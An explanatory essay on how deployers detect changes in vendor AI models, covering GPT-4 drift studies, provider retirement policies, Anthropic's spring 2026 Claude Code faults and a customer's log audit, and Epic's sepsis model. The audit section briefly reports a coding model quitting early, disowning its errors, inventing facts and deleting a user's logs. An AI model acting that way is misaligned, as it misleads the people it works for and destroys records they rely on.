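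Many readers of a study of GPT-4 concluded that the model had become less capable, as some users already suspected. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the study showed a change in behavior but no loss of capability. A model gets its capabilities mainly from a long, expensive first stage of training, which the company does not repeat. Companies do regularly repeat the cheaper training that follows, which shapes how the model responds to a given prompt and can bring out or suppress a capability. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o two years later used this cheaper training.

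They also found a flaw in the first version of the study, which had tested only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always called them prime and the June version nearly always called them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing, and that the June version's guess happened to be wrong for every number in the study.

Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers, which make up half of the test behind the figures above. A model that always answered "prime" would score only 50 percent on it, so the March version's 84 percent can't all be guessing. The two groups probably reached different conclusions because they tested different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range. About two-thirds of those end in an even digit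 or a 5, and the March version could apparently recognize these easy ones. Without the instruction to think step by step, the March version scored only 60 percent, so most of the later drop came from the June version answering at once. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, although it doesn't prove that a better prompt would have restored the old score.

When a deployer's prompts stop working, the remedy depends on which explanation is right, though the deployer may not care at first because its product is broken either way. If the model has lost a capability, the deployer needs another model or a person to do the work. If only the model's behavior has changed, a new prompt or a few lines of code may be enough.

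In the study's programming task, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for code only. Between March and June, the share of answers that ran without editing and passed the tests fell from 52 to 10 percent. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which chat windows use to display code neatly but which stop a program from running. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June, so the code itself had improved. But a deployer that passed the answers straight to another program would have seen its product fail.

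The provider could not be expected to repair this centrally, since it doesn't know what each customer's software does with an answer, and other customers may like the new format. Someone at the deployer has to look at the failed outputs and know what the next program expects. The division of labor leaves this knowledge of the deployer's own work with the deployer. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

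Overall scores can hide changes that matter to a particular deployer. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell only from 87 to 82 percent, but 12 percent of its answers were different, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Some differences are due to chance. GPT-3.5 changed 27 percent of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, but the March version gave different answers to 2.8 percent of the questions when asked twice, and the June version to 7 percent. Kaplan calls a comparison of a model with itself a null test, and argues that without one nobody can tell a real change from noise. The insurer would also need to run a null test before blaming an update for a few different answers.

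### How long a pinned version lasts

Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI still offered both. Providers eventually retire old models, partly to free computers for new ones, and deployers who pinned a retired model then have to switch to another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (in *Model deprecations*) publish rules for retiring models, given below as of early December 2026.

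| Provider | Minimum notice | What happens to requests for the old model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialized variants, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | They stop working |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | 2 weeks for previews and for changes to "latest" names | For several recent models, they go to a newer model |

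OpenAI allows itself to retire models on shorter notice for safety or legal reasons. It also gave shorter notice for the pinned versions of GPT-4o, announcing on October 14, 2026 that they would end on January 14, 2027, but it listed no reason. ChatGPT users had already lost GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, two weeks after eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported the plan. An undated model name may not outlast the dated one. OpenAI is retiring both names for GPT-5 mini on December 11, which confused at least one customer on its developer forum.

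OpenAI and Anthropic both advise customers to test the replacement on their own tasks before switching. In their tests, Chen and colleagues lowered a setting called temperature to make answers less random. Anthropic removed this setting from its newest API version in October 2026, and Google has marked it for removal, so deployers may have to repeat each question more often to tell whether a difference in answers reflects a real change or chance. OpenAI also set November 30 as the shutdown date for its hosted testing tool, which is a reason to keep test cases somewhere the provider doesn't control.

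Google's practice weakens pinning the most. Google recommends "stable" names for finished products and says the models behind them usually don't change. But on October 8, 2026, it announced in its release notes that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released for general use eight weeks earlier, were now going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In September, it had told existing users of its 2.5 models that these would stay available until further notice. That notice came for Gemini 2.5 Pro on November 2, and requests for it have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

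Rerouting keeps a deployer's service running even if nobody there read the notice. Google Cloud, the company's platform for businesses, typically returns an error instead when a deployer requests a retired model. The error interrupts the work, but the deployer learns from it that the model is gone. With rerouting, an insurer that had tested one model could end up using another under the old name, and its claims handlers might notice only when the dates came out wrong again.

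## The Claude Code faults of spring 2026

Customers can also get worse results from a model that has not changed. This happened in March and April 2026 to users of Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. In Claude Code, a Claude model works on a programmer's task largely alone, reading files, editing them and running commands. Users complained for weeks that the work had become careless. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem dated April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, so pinning a model version would not have protected anyone.

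By then a customer had already audited the decline using his own records. Comparing the two accounts shows what a provider and a deployer can each find out about the same problem.

### Three changes on different schedules

Claude models can reason in writing before they act. More reasoning usually improves the result, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance, so Claude Code has an effort setting that controls it. In February 2026 the default for Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, was high. For some users, the model reasoned so long that the screen seemed frozen, and on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. It announced the change in a dialog inside the tool and in that day's release notes. NewReleases' copy of the notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, describes medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". Users could switch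 back, but most stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 and later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

On March 26 Anthropic made a change meant to save computing when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning with each new request, which gives the model a record of why it made its earlier edits. The change was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting it with every later request in that session, leaving only the most recent piece. The model kept working with less and less of that record. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

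On April 16 Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To counter this, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The limit made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Whose work it harmed | What they could notice |
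|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users who kept the default | Less intelligent work |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools, allowances running out early |
| Length limit | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Worse code |

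Two programmers could have experienced the faults very differently. One who had set the effort to high and never took a long break would have noticed nothing until April 16. Another who kept the default effort and resumed the previous day's session every morning would have seen a decline on March 4, another on March 26, and partial recoveries on April 7 and 10. If they had compared notes in late March, the first might well have blamed the second's prompts.

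Anthropic received complaints from many such people at once, which together gave the impression of a broad but inconsistent decline. It began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Even experienced users could not easily guess the cause. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set the effort to maximum and still found the tool "extremely sloppy" in the first half of April. The lower default effort setting could not have caused this, but the deletion bug might have.

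### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic's tests did show that lower effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how users would feel about the tradeoff.

The deletion bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and the staff's daily use of the tool. It appeared only in sessions that were resumed after being left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its own review tool on the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

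Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it had chosen. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus models.

The division-of-labor hypothesis depends on the provider being able to judge the product better than its customers can. Anthropic had far more data and expertise than any customer, but its staff did not always use the same version as customers, and its tests did not cover everything customers did. Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to use more gradual releases for changes that might reduce intelligence.

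### An audit from a customer's own logs

In early April a long complaint appeared on Claude Code's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD, and the press treated the analysis as hers. But Claude had written the analysis from the logs of a programmer named Ben Vanik, who also published it under his own account as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

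The audit covers 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. They contain 234,760 tool calls, single actions such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing anything, so Vanik compared how often the model read files with how often it edited them.

| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files the model had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
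|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Vanik attributed the faults to the model reasoning less than before. A model that reasons at length can plan which files to read, remember the project's rules and catch its own mistakes. With little reasoning, it takes the action that requires the least work, which is often to edit immediately. One symptom was that the model inserted new code between a comment and the function the comment described, because it had not read that part of the file.

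From early March, Claude Code stopped storing the reasoning in readable form. Vanik estimated its length from a signature attached to each piece of reasoning, which had correlated closely with the length while both were available (0.971 across 7,146 pieces). By this estimate, the typical piece shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after mid-March. He concluded that Anthropic had cut the reasoning before hiding it, and that hiding it kept users from noticing.

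The figures have several weaknesses. In early March Vanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, so the kind of work changed at the same time as the quality. The discussion of costs mentions this change, but the comparison of reads and edits doesn't adjust for it. Some of the usage figures must also be incomplete, because they show 5,608 prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to Anthropic, and every prompt needs at least one request. The reported 80-fold rise in requests by March is therefore unreliable.

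Vanik also wrote a script that stopped the model from quitting early or disowning errors. It triggered 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But he wrote it in response to this behavior, so the lack of earlier triggers is weak evidence that the behavior was new.

The counts of reads and edits are better evidence because they come from many recorded actions and do not depend on anyone's opinion of the code or on seeing the reasoning.

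### The provider's objection

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub, and then on the forum Hacker News, that Claude Code had only stopped displaying the reasoning, to save the time needed to summarize it, and that the model reasoned as much as before. Claude might have found no reasoning in the stored files and wrongly concluded that none had taken place.

This is a good objection to treating hidden reasoning as missing reasoning, but it doesn't affect the counts of reads and edits. It also can't explain the estimated drop in February, when the reasoning was still fully visible. Cherny acknowledged that two other changes could have contributed to that drop. Anthropic introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason, on February 9, and lowered the default effort in early March. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a drop by late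 February.

Cherny suggested settings that would restore more reasoning, and the GitHub complaint was soon closed. In the discussion below Cherny's reply, Vanik said he had already set the effort to maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. He also accused Anthropic of varying the amount of reasoning with the load on its servers. His own data give this little support, because after March 8 the estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours than during them. He pointed out, however, that the worst hours, around 5 and 7 p.m. Pacific time, are busy for the internet in general. Anthropic denies that it ever degrades its models on purpose.

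Later in the same discussion, a user who always worked at high effort sent Cherny the identifiers of five faulty conversations. Cherny looked them up and confirmed that effort was set to high. The model had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested turning it off. The user did, and soon reported similarly poor results.

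### What each side could establish

Vanik was right that the tool had become worse for work like his and that the problem might lie in the model's reasoning. Two of Anthropic's three causes involved reasoning, since the model reasoned less at medium effort and the bug made it lose its earlier reasoning. The third, the length limit, was introduced after his logs ended. But he linked the decline to the hiding of the reasoning, which began within a day of the change to a lower default effort. It is almost impossible for someone outside the company to separate the effects of two changes made so close together.

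Anthropic could separate the faults because it knew what it had changed and when. It could also look up how much the model had reasoned in a particular turn, and it had the code for all the parts that interacted to produce the deletion bug. Customers had to take Anthropic's word that the hidden reasoning was unchanged. Vanik proposed that providers report the amount of reasoning with each answer, even if its content stayed hidden. A deployer could then check for a drop without learning anything the provider wanted to keep private.

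Customers relied on Anthropic to find out about some of the three causes more than others. Anthropic had announced the lower default. The length limit was in Claude Code's instructions, which some users had already worked out how to read and alter. But someone would have had to go looking for it, because the April 16 entries in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) do not mention it, though they list dozens of other changes, including minor ones such as how the tool names its planning files.

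Before the postmortem, Anthropic had attributed the complaints to deliberate changes it had already announced. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that some customers felt blamed. One engineer said he had started to question the quality of his own work. A wrong explanation can do harm that silence does not, because operators who believe they caused a fault will try to fix it by changing their own habits and may stop reporting it.

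### Dates that remain unexplained

The earliest change in the postmortem is from March 4, but Vanik's ratio of reads to edits had already fallen from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 in the week of February 16. Adaptive thinking fits the timing of this drop, but the postmortem does not mention it. The user who sent in the five conversations dated his trouble to March 20–23. He worked at high effort, so the lower default did not apply to him, and the deletion bug did not exist yet. One person's recollection could be a coincidence, but Cherny had found a fault in that user's sessions that none of the three changes obviously explains.

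It is also unclear when the lower default ended for everyone. Anthropic gives April 7, but Claude Code Cheat Sheet's *Mantle for Bedrock, smarter defaults, and cleaner hooks* (2026) says that week's release raised the default for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid by usage or went through another cloud company. According to claudekit, another unofficial guide, individual Pro and Max subscribers got the higher default only in version 2.1.117, after the version in which Anthropic considered all three problems resolved (2.1.116). If the guides are right, an individual subscriber who compared work from before and after April 7 would have been using medium effort both times, and might have concluded that the fix had failed.

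### Logs that disappear after 30 days

Most of Vanik's January logs were gone, and he wrote that Claude had deleted them. The remaining logs began on January 30, and the first partial week had 21.8 reads per edit, compared with 6.3 the following week. That is the largest fall in the record, and it came before any change that either side has named. Without the missing logs, Vanik could not check whether 21.8 was normal for his work or the result of a few unusual days.

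Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Vanik thought the default was 20 days. Willison had complained about the 30-day deletion in October 2025. Users can change the period with the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting. Under Anthropic's newer rules, Claude Code generally keeps transcripts from its desktop app and from Cowork, a related product, indefinitely unless the user sets a limit.

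The default 30-day retention period for transcripts was too short for this episode. By about April 3, a programmer using the default had no transcripts left from before Anthropic lowered the effort, and Anthropic had not yet reversed the change. When the postmortem came out on April 23, the oldest remaining transcripts were from around March 24, just early enough to cover the deletion bug.

The postmortem identified the condition that triggered the bug, so such a programmer could have used those transcripts to check whether sessions resumed after an hour's break went worse than sessions without one. This is close to the sorting test suggested for the insurer's operators. The programmer would have had to act quickly, because the last transcripts from the period of the bug would have disappeared around May 10.

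Keeping logs for a year takes little storage, but Claude Code stores them as plain text, and they may contain confidential code or customer data. A deployer that wants to avoid this risk could keep only a few dozen representative tasks and their results.

### How many cases a test needs

Saved cases help only if there are enough of them. Suppose a deployer runs a set of tasks on an old and a new version and counts how many succeed. It wants a test with 5 percent significance, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and 80 percent power, which detects a real decline of the chosen size four times in five. If each version gets different tasks, a standard formula for the number of tasks per version is:

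n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p is the old success rate and q is the new one, while 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for that significance and power. For a fall from 80 to 77 percent:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

A fall from 80 to 65 percent is five times as large and much easier to see:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.15² ≈ 135

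The deployer can do better by running the same tasks on both versions, because then it doesn't matter that some tasks are harder than others. Only the tasks whose result changes carry information. If b is the share that newly fail and c the share that newly pass, the approximate number of tasks is:

n = 7.84 × (b + c) / (b − c)²

If 5 percent newly fail and 2 percent newly pass, the success rate again falls by 3 points, but the test needs far fewer tasks:

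n = 7.84 × 0.07 / 0.03² ≈ 610

The chance differences that a null test measures can reduce this advantage. If they raised the shares to 10 and 7 percent, the deployer would need about 1,480 tasks to detect the same 3-point fall.

The insurer might have 100 saved forms with correct answers. If 2 percent of them went from failing to passing, it could reliably detect an overall fall of about 11 percentage points. It would most likely miss a loss as small as the one Anthropic eventually found in its evaluation, so it has little choice but to rely on the provider for small average declines. It could detect a larger loss itself. Nolan reported that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. Kennedy did not give the size of the test, but a few dozen cases would be enough to detect a fall of that size in a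 success rate.

Testing every update also produces false alarms. Anthropic released nine versions of Claude Code between April 13 and 18. At that pace, a deployer that tested each one at 5 percent significance would get a false alarm about every two weeks. A small deployer could test less often, or check any alarm on new cases before acting on it.

A deployer that knows when a fault occurs needs far fewer test cases to detect it. Suppose one session in five resumes after a long break, and a bug lowers the success rate in those sessions from 80 to 65 percent. Across all sessions, the rate falls only to 77 percent. A deployer that tests a random mix of sessions needs about 2,900 cases per version, but one that suspects long breaks can test only resumed sessions and needs about 135. An operator who mentions that the tool loses earlier context after a lunch break could therefore make testing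 feasible for a small deployer that can't run thousands of cases.

### Customers as the provider's detectors

The same remark would be valuable to the provider. At the end of its postmortem, Anthropic thanked users who had sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online, and said they had ultimately made it possible to find and fix the problems. Specific examples also helped in Cherny's exchange with the high-effort user. He had responded to general complaints about laziness by suggesting different settings, but five identified conversations led him to particular turns that contained no reasoning.

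*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of help matters, using incidents in Microsoft's cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other services, and automated monitors detected the rest. "People" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as customers, so the share that came from customers is unknown. Users often reported that a model had returned a bad answer without an error message, which a monitor that watches for failed or slow requests can easily miss.

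People's reports were fairly reliable, since 6.6 percent of the AI incidents they reported were false alarms, compared with 11 percent for the monitors. But Microsoft took longer to deal with the incidents people reported and more often sent them to the wrong team first. A monitor's alert typically identifies the service at fault and may include diagnostic data and a link to instructions, while a customer may write only that the answers have become strange. A customer who could describe the conditions of a failure would probably get it fixed sooner, although the study did not test this.

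Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and better monitors may have reduced the share of human reports since 2024. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as evidence that automated detection is insufficient. It adds that some incidents with diffuse effects may be discovered only if the people harmed report them.

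Central fixes could therefore undermine the reporting they depend on. Operators who never learn what was wrong may stop reporting, like the hospital nurses, or describe faults too vaguely to help. The provider would then take longer to find the next fault, which would also harm customers who never reported anything.

A provider with a very large number of customers may need only a few observant ones like Vanik, and the others could benefit from the fixes without doing any of the work. But reporting a fault well takes time. Vanik gave up a day of programming for his analysis, and any improvement that followed helped his competitors too. Expert programmers also tend to find faults that affect expert programmers. They would not have discovered that a model confuses two dates on an insurance form, so the provider would have to hear about that from someone who handles claims.

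## Sepsis prediction: which hospitals can check a vendor's model

Hospitals should find it easier than most deployers to audit an AI model, because they already record every patient's test results, treatment and outcome. But many hospitals have no one to turn those records into a test of the model. The best-documented example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*.

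Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018. The model came inside the record software hospitals already used, and hundreds of them switched it on. Every 15 minutes it combined a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a risk score (MedCity News, 2021), and a high enough score triggered an alert. The formula gave each kind of data a fixed weight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed the model, and no outside party had tested it before its release.

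### What Michigan found in 2021

One customer was Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients there in 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations. The figures below are their counts for an alert at a score of 6 or higher, converted to rates per 1,000 hospitalizations and rounded.

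| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 |
| No alert | 44 | 774 |

The model's *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, was 33 percent (22 of 66). Its *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct, was 12 percent (22 of 181).

Both figures depend on the score a hospital chooses for triggering alerts, but the *area under the curve* (AUC) does not. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hospitalization with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

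An alert is also of little use if the doctor has already started treatment. The model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about 5 per 1,000 hospitalizations. Staff would have had to deal with alerts in 181 hospitalizations to find those 5. (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes the 183 as 7 percent of the patients whose antibiotics were late, but they were 7 percent of all sepsis patients.) Healthcare Innovation noted that staff who reassessed patients every time the score passed 6 would have needed to see 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

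Epic objected that Michigan had set the alert threshold low, which produces more false alarms. This is true, but at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more cases, and its AUC would have been the same. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated Epic's system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

Much of the disagreement came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid and which are a poor guide to when an illness began. A Michigan researcher said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already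 suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards can look accurate without providing any new information.

A model with a poor AUC can still be useful. In a randomized study at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, warnings from the first version went to pharmacists as well as to the clinicians treating the patient. Patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment, according to Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Involving pharmacists may have made up for some of the model's weakness.

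### Why nurses and doctors could not find the fault alone

The people who received the alerts knew something was wrong. One clinician told MedCity News that alerts came two or three times a day and left nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient. STAT reports that doctors began to ignore the alerts and some hospitals turned them off.

However, the operators could see false alarms but not missed cases. A missed case produces no alert, and a nurse who treats a patient with sepsis has no particular reason to check whether the software had predicted it. To find the missed cases, someone has to start with all the patients who had sepsis and look up their earlier scores. This takes access to the stored scores, a defensible definition of sepsis, and enough statistical skill to compare the two. Michigan had all three, and its study was the first independent validation to be published,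 three years after Epic released the model.

Other hospitals could not assume that Michigan's result applied to them. A later study of nine hospitals, reported by the University of Michigan, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, a good result. Each hospital had to test the model on its own patients to find out how well it worked there.

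### A repair that needs local work

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version replaced the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, which a hospital can train on data from its own past patients. Epic recommended that hospitals do this before using the model, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of failing organs around the time doctors suspect an infection. An Epic spokesperson said that Sepsis-3 had not existed when the company developed the first model, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, two years before the first model's release.

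Hospitals had to act to benefit from this repair. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update for everyone at once, but Epic could not have done all the work itself, because the repair needed each hospital's data. In August 2025, almost three years after the second version's release, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organizations still used the first.

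*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of the second version so far. It covers 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems: Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory in Atlanta and MetroHealth. All four had first trained the model on their own past patients. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. The counts below are per 1,000 visits, calculated from the published rates.

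| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Sepsis cases caught | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 25 | 16 | about 165 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 38 | 26 | about 110 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 21 | 14 | about 62 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 11 | 7 | about 43 |

The second version was clearly better. The first version was still running in the background at all four sites, which allowed a fair comparison on the same patients. Its AUC was only 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figure for the new model, 0.83 to 0.86, was also fairly accurate this time. But 74 to 87 percent of alerts were still false, depending on the site.

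A hospital can't, for example, copy another hospital's threshold. A threshold of 14 caught 60 percent of cases at Michigan, while at Emory a threshold of 37 caught the same share. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, and staff would not have seen an error message.

The model's usefulness in a patient's first hour also depends on how quickly the hospital gets the result of a common blood test. Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless the result is available. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without the test result. These patients made up 10 percent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 percent at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases that Michigan's alerts caught from 60 percent to about 42 percent. A hospital with a slow laboratory needs to know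 this, but could learn it from a good notice without doing any statistics.

The researchers advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients, suppress repeated alerts and plan how staff will sort true alarms from false ones. All four in the study had trained the model locally, so the researchers could not say how well it works without local training. The evidence is therefore weakest for the hospitals least able to do that training. The study also didn't measure whether fewer patients died. Alerts may have prompted doctors to order some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look better than it was.

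### Who tests on their own patients

*Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) provides the main national evidence, based on 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79 percent used models from the company that supplied their electronic records, 61 percent had tested their models for accuracy with data from their own health system, and 44 percent had tested them for bias, meaning whether they work worse for some groups of patients.

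Out of every 1,000 hospitals, about 650 used predictive models. Of those, about 250 had not tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and about 365 had not tested for bias. Most hospitals with models used them to predict how inpatients would fare, so the untested models were not only scheduling tools.

Hospitals were more likely to test models if they developed models themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. These advantages often occur together, since a wealthy hospital system can afford the data scientists who build models. Still, the link with in-house development fits the idea that absorptive capacity is a by-product of doing the work oneself. To build a sepsis model, a hospital has to decide what counts as sepsis, clean its data and match each patient to an outcome. It can then use the same data to check Epic's model.

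A public hospital can evidently audit a vendor if it employs people for the job, so money isn't the only thing that matters. MetroHealth, one of the four sites in the 2026 study, serves many patients who have trouble paying for care. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments in Houston. Some of these researchers worked in the county health system's own data science department.

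In 2024, the latest year with federal figures, 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records, up from 66 percent in 2023. The federal health technology office, now called ONC, reports that most hospitals tested models for accuracy and bias and checked them after introducing them, but fewer did so for all or most of their models (ASTP, 2025). A hospital that tests its sepsis model but not its other models can truthfully say that it tests, so a yes-or-no figure overstates how much hospitals know about the models they use. The brief adds that small, rural and independent hospitals were slower to adopt predictive AI.

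### A gap is not proof of a loss

These surveys do not show that hospitals lost the ability to test models by buying them. Nong and colleagues compared different hospitals at one time, whereas the colonoscopy study compared the same centers before and after AI arrived. A rural hospital with no data scientist in 2024 probably had none in 2014 either, so it had no such ability to lose when Epic's model arrived. It may even have gained a tool it could never have built.

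Better evidence for the lost-experience hypothesis would come from hospitals that switched from building their own models to using a vendor's. The hypothesis would gain support if these hospitals kept testing at the old rate for a few years and then stopped, while similar hospitals that still built models kept testing. The hospital survey repeats its questions about models, so researchers might be able to follow such hospitals over time. They would need to ask what the tests consisted of, because "we evaluated it" could mean anything from a full study like Michigan's to a meeting with the vendor.

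The sepsis case is mixed evidence. The division of labor failed at first, because Epic's own figures did not predict how the model would perform at Michigan. But Michigan made its test public, and later hospitals benefited from it without repeating it. They could not use it to determine their own threshold or rate of missed cases.

A missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous whether a hospital lost the ability to audit the model or never had it, but the remedy differs. A hospital that is losing its skills might keep them by retaining two analysts, while one that never had them needs outside help.

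### A federal label, and its repeal

One form of help was HTI-1, a rule finalized in December 2023 that made vendors describe their models. Since January 2025, certified health record software has had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool it supplies. More than 96 percent of US hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists items such as who developed and funded the tool, when they revised it, what it should and should not be used for, and what data went into training and testing it. Vendors also had to keep the information current and manage the tool's risks.

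In October 2026 ONC finalized another rule, HTI-5, which removes these requirements as of December 28. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, summarizes the agency's reasoning that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) adds that lowering barriers for developers should increase competition and so give hospitals more choice.

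The point about clinicians is probably right, but they were never the most likely readers. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the descriptions, and some pointed out that the real readers are the staff who choose, approve and monitor a hospital's software. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of an online guide to clinical AI, includes the required information in its checklist for approving new tools. It also notes that several academic medical centers adopted the same format for their own models, but these hospitals already had staff to read the information.

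If the rule had existed in 2018, a description of Epic's first model that listed billing codes as the source of its sepsis definition would have helped a hospital anticipate trouble, because a sepsis specialist would have recognized the weakness. The description would have been much less useful for auditing. Even when a vendor honestly reports a good AUC from its own test, as Epic did, the hospital still has to find out whether the figure holds for its patients.

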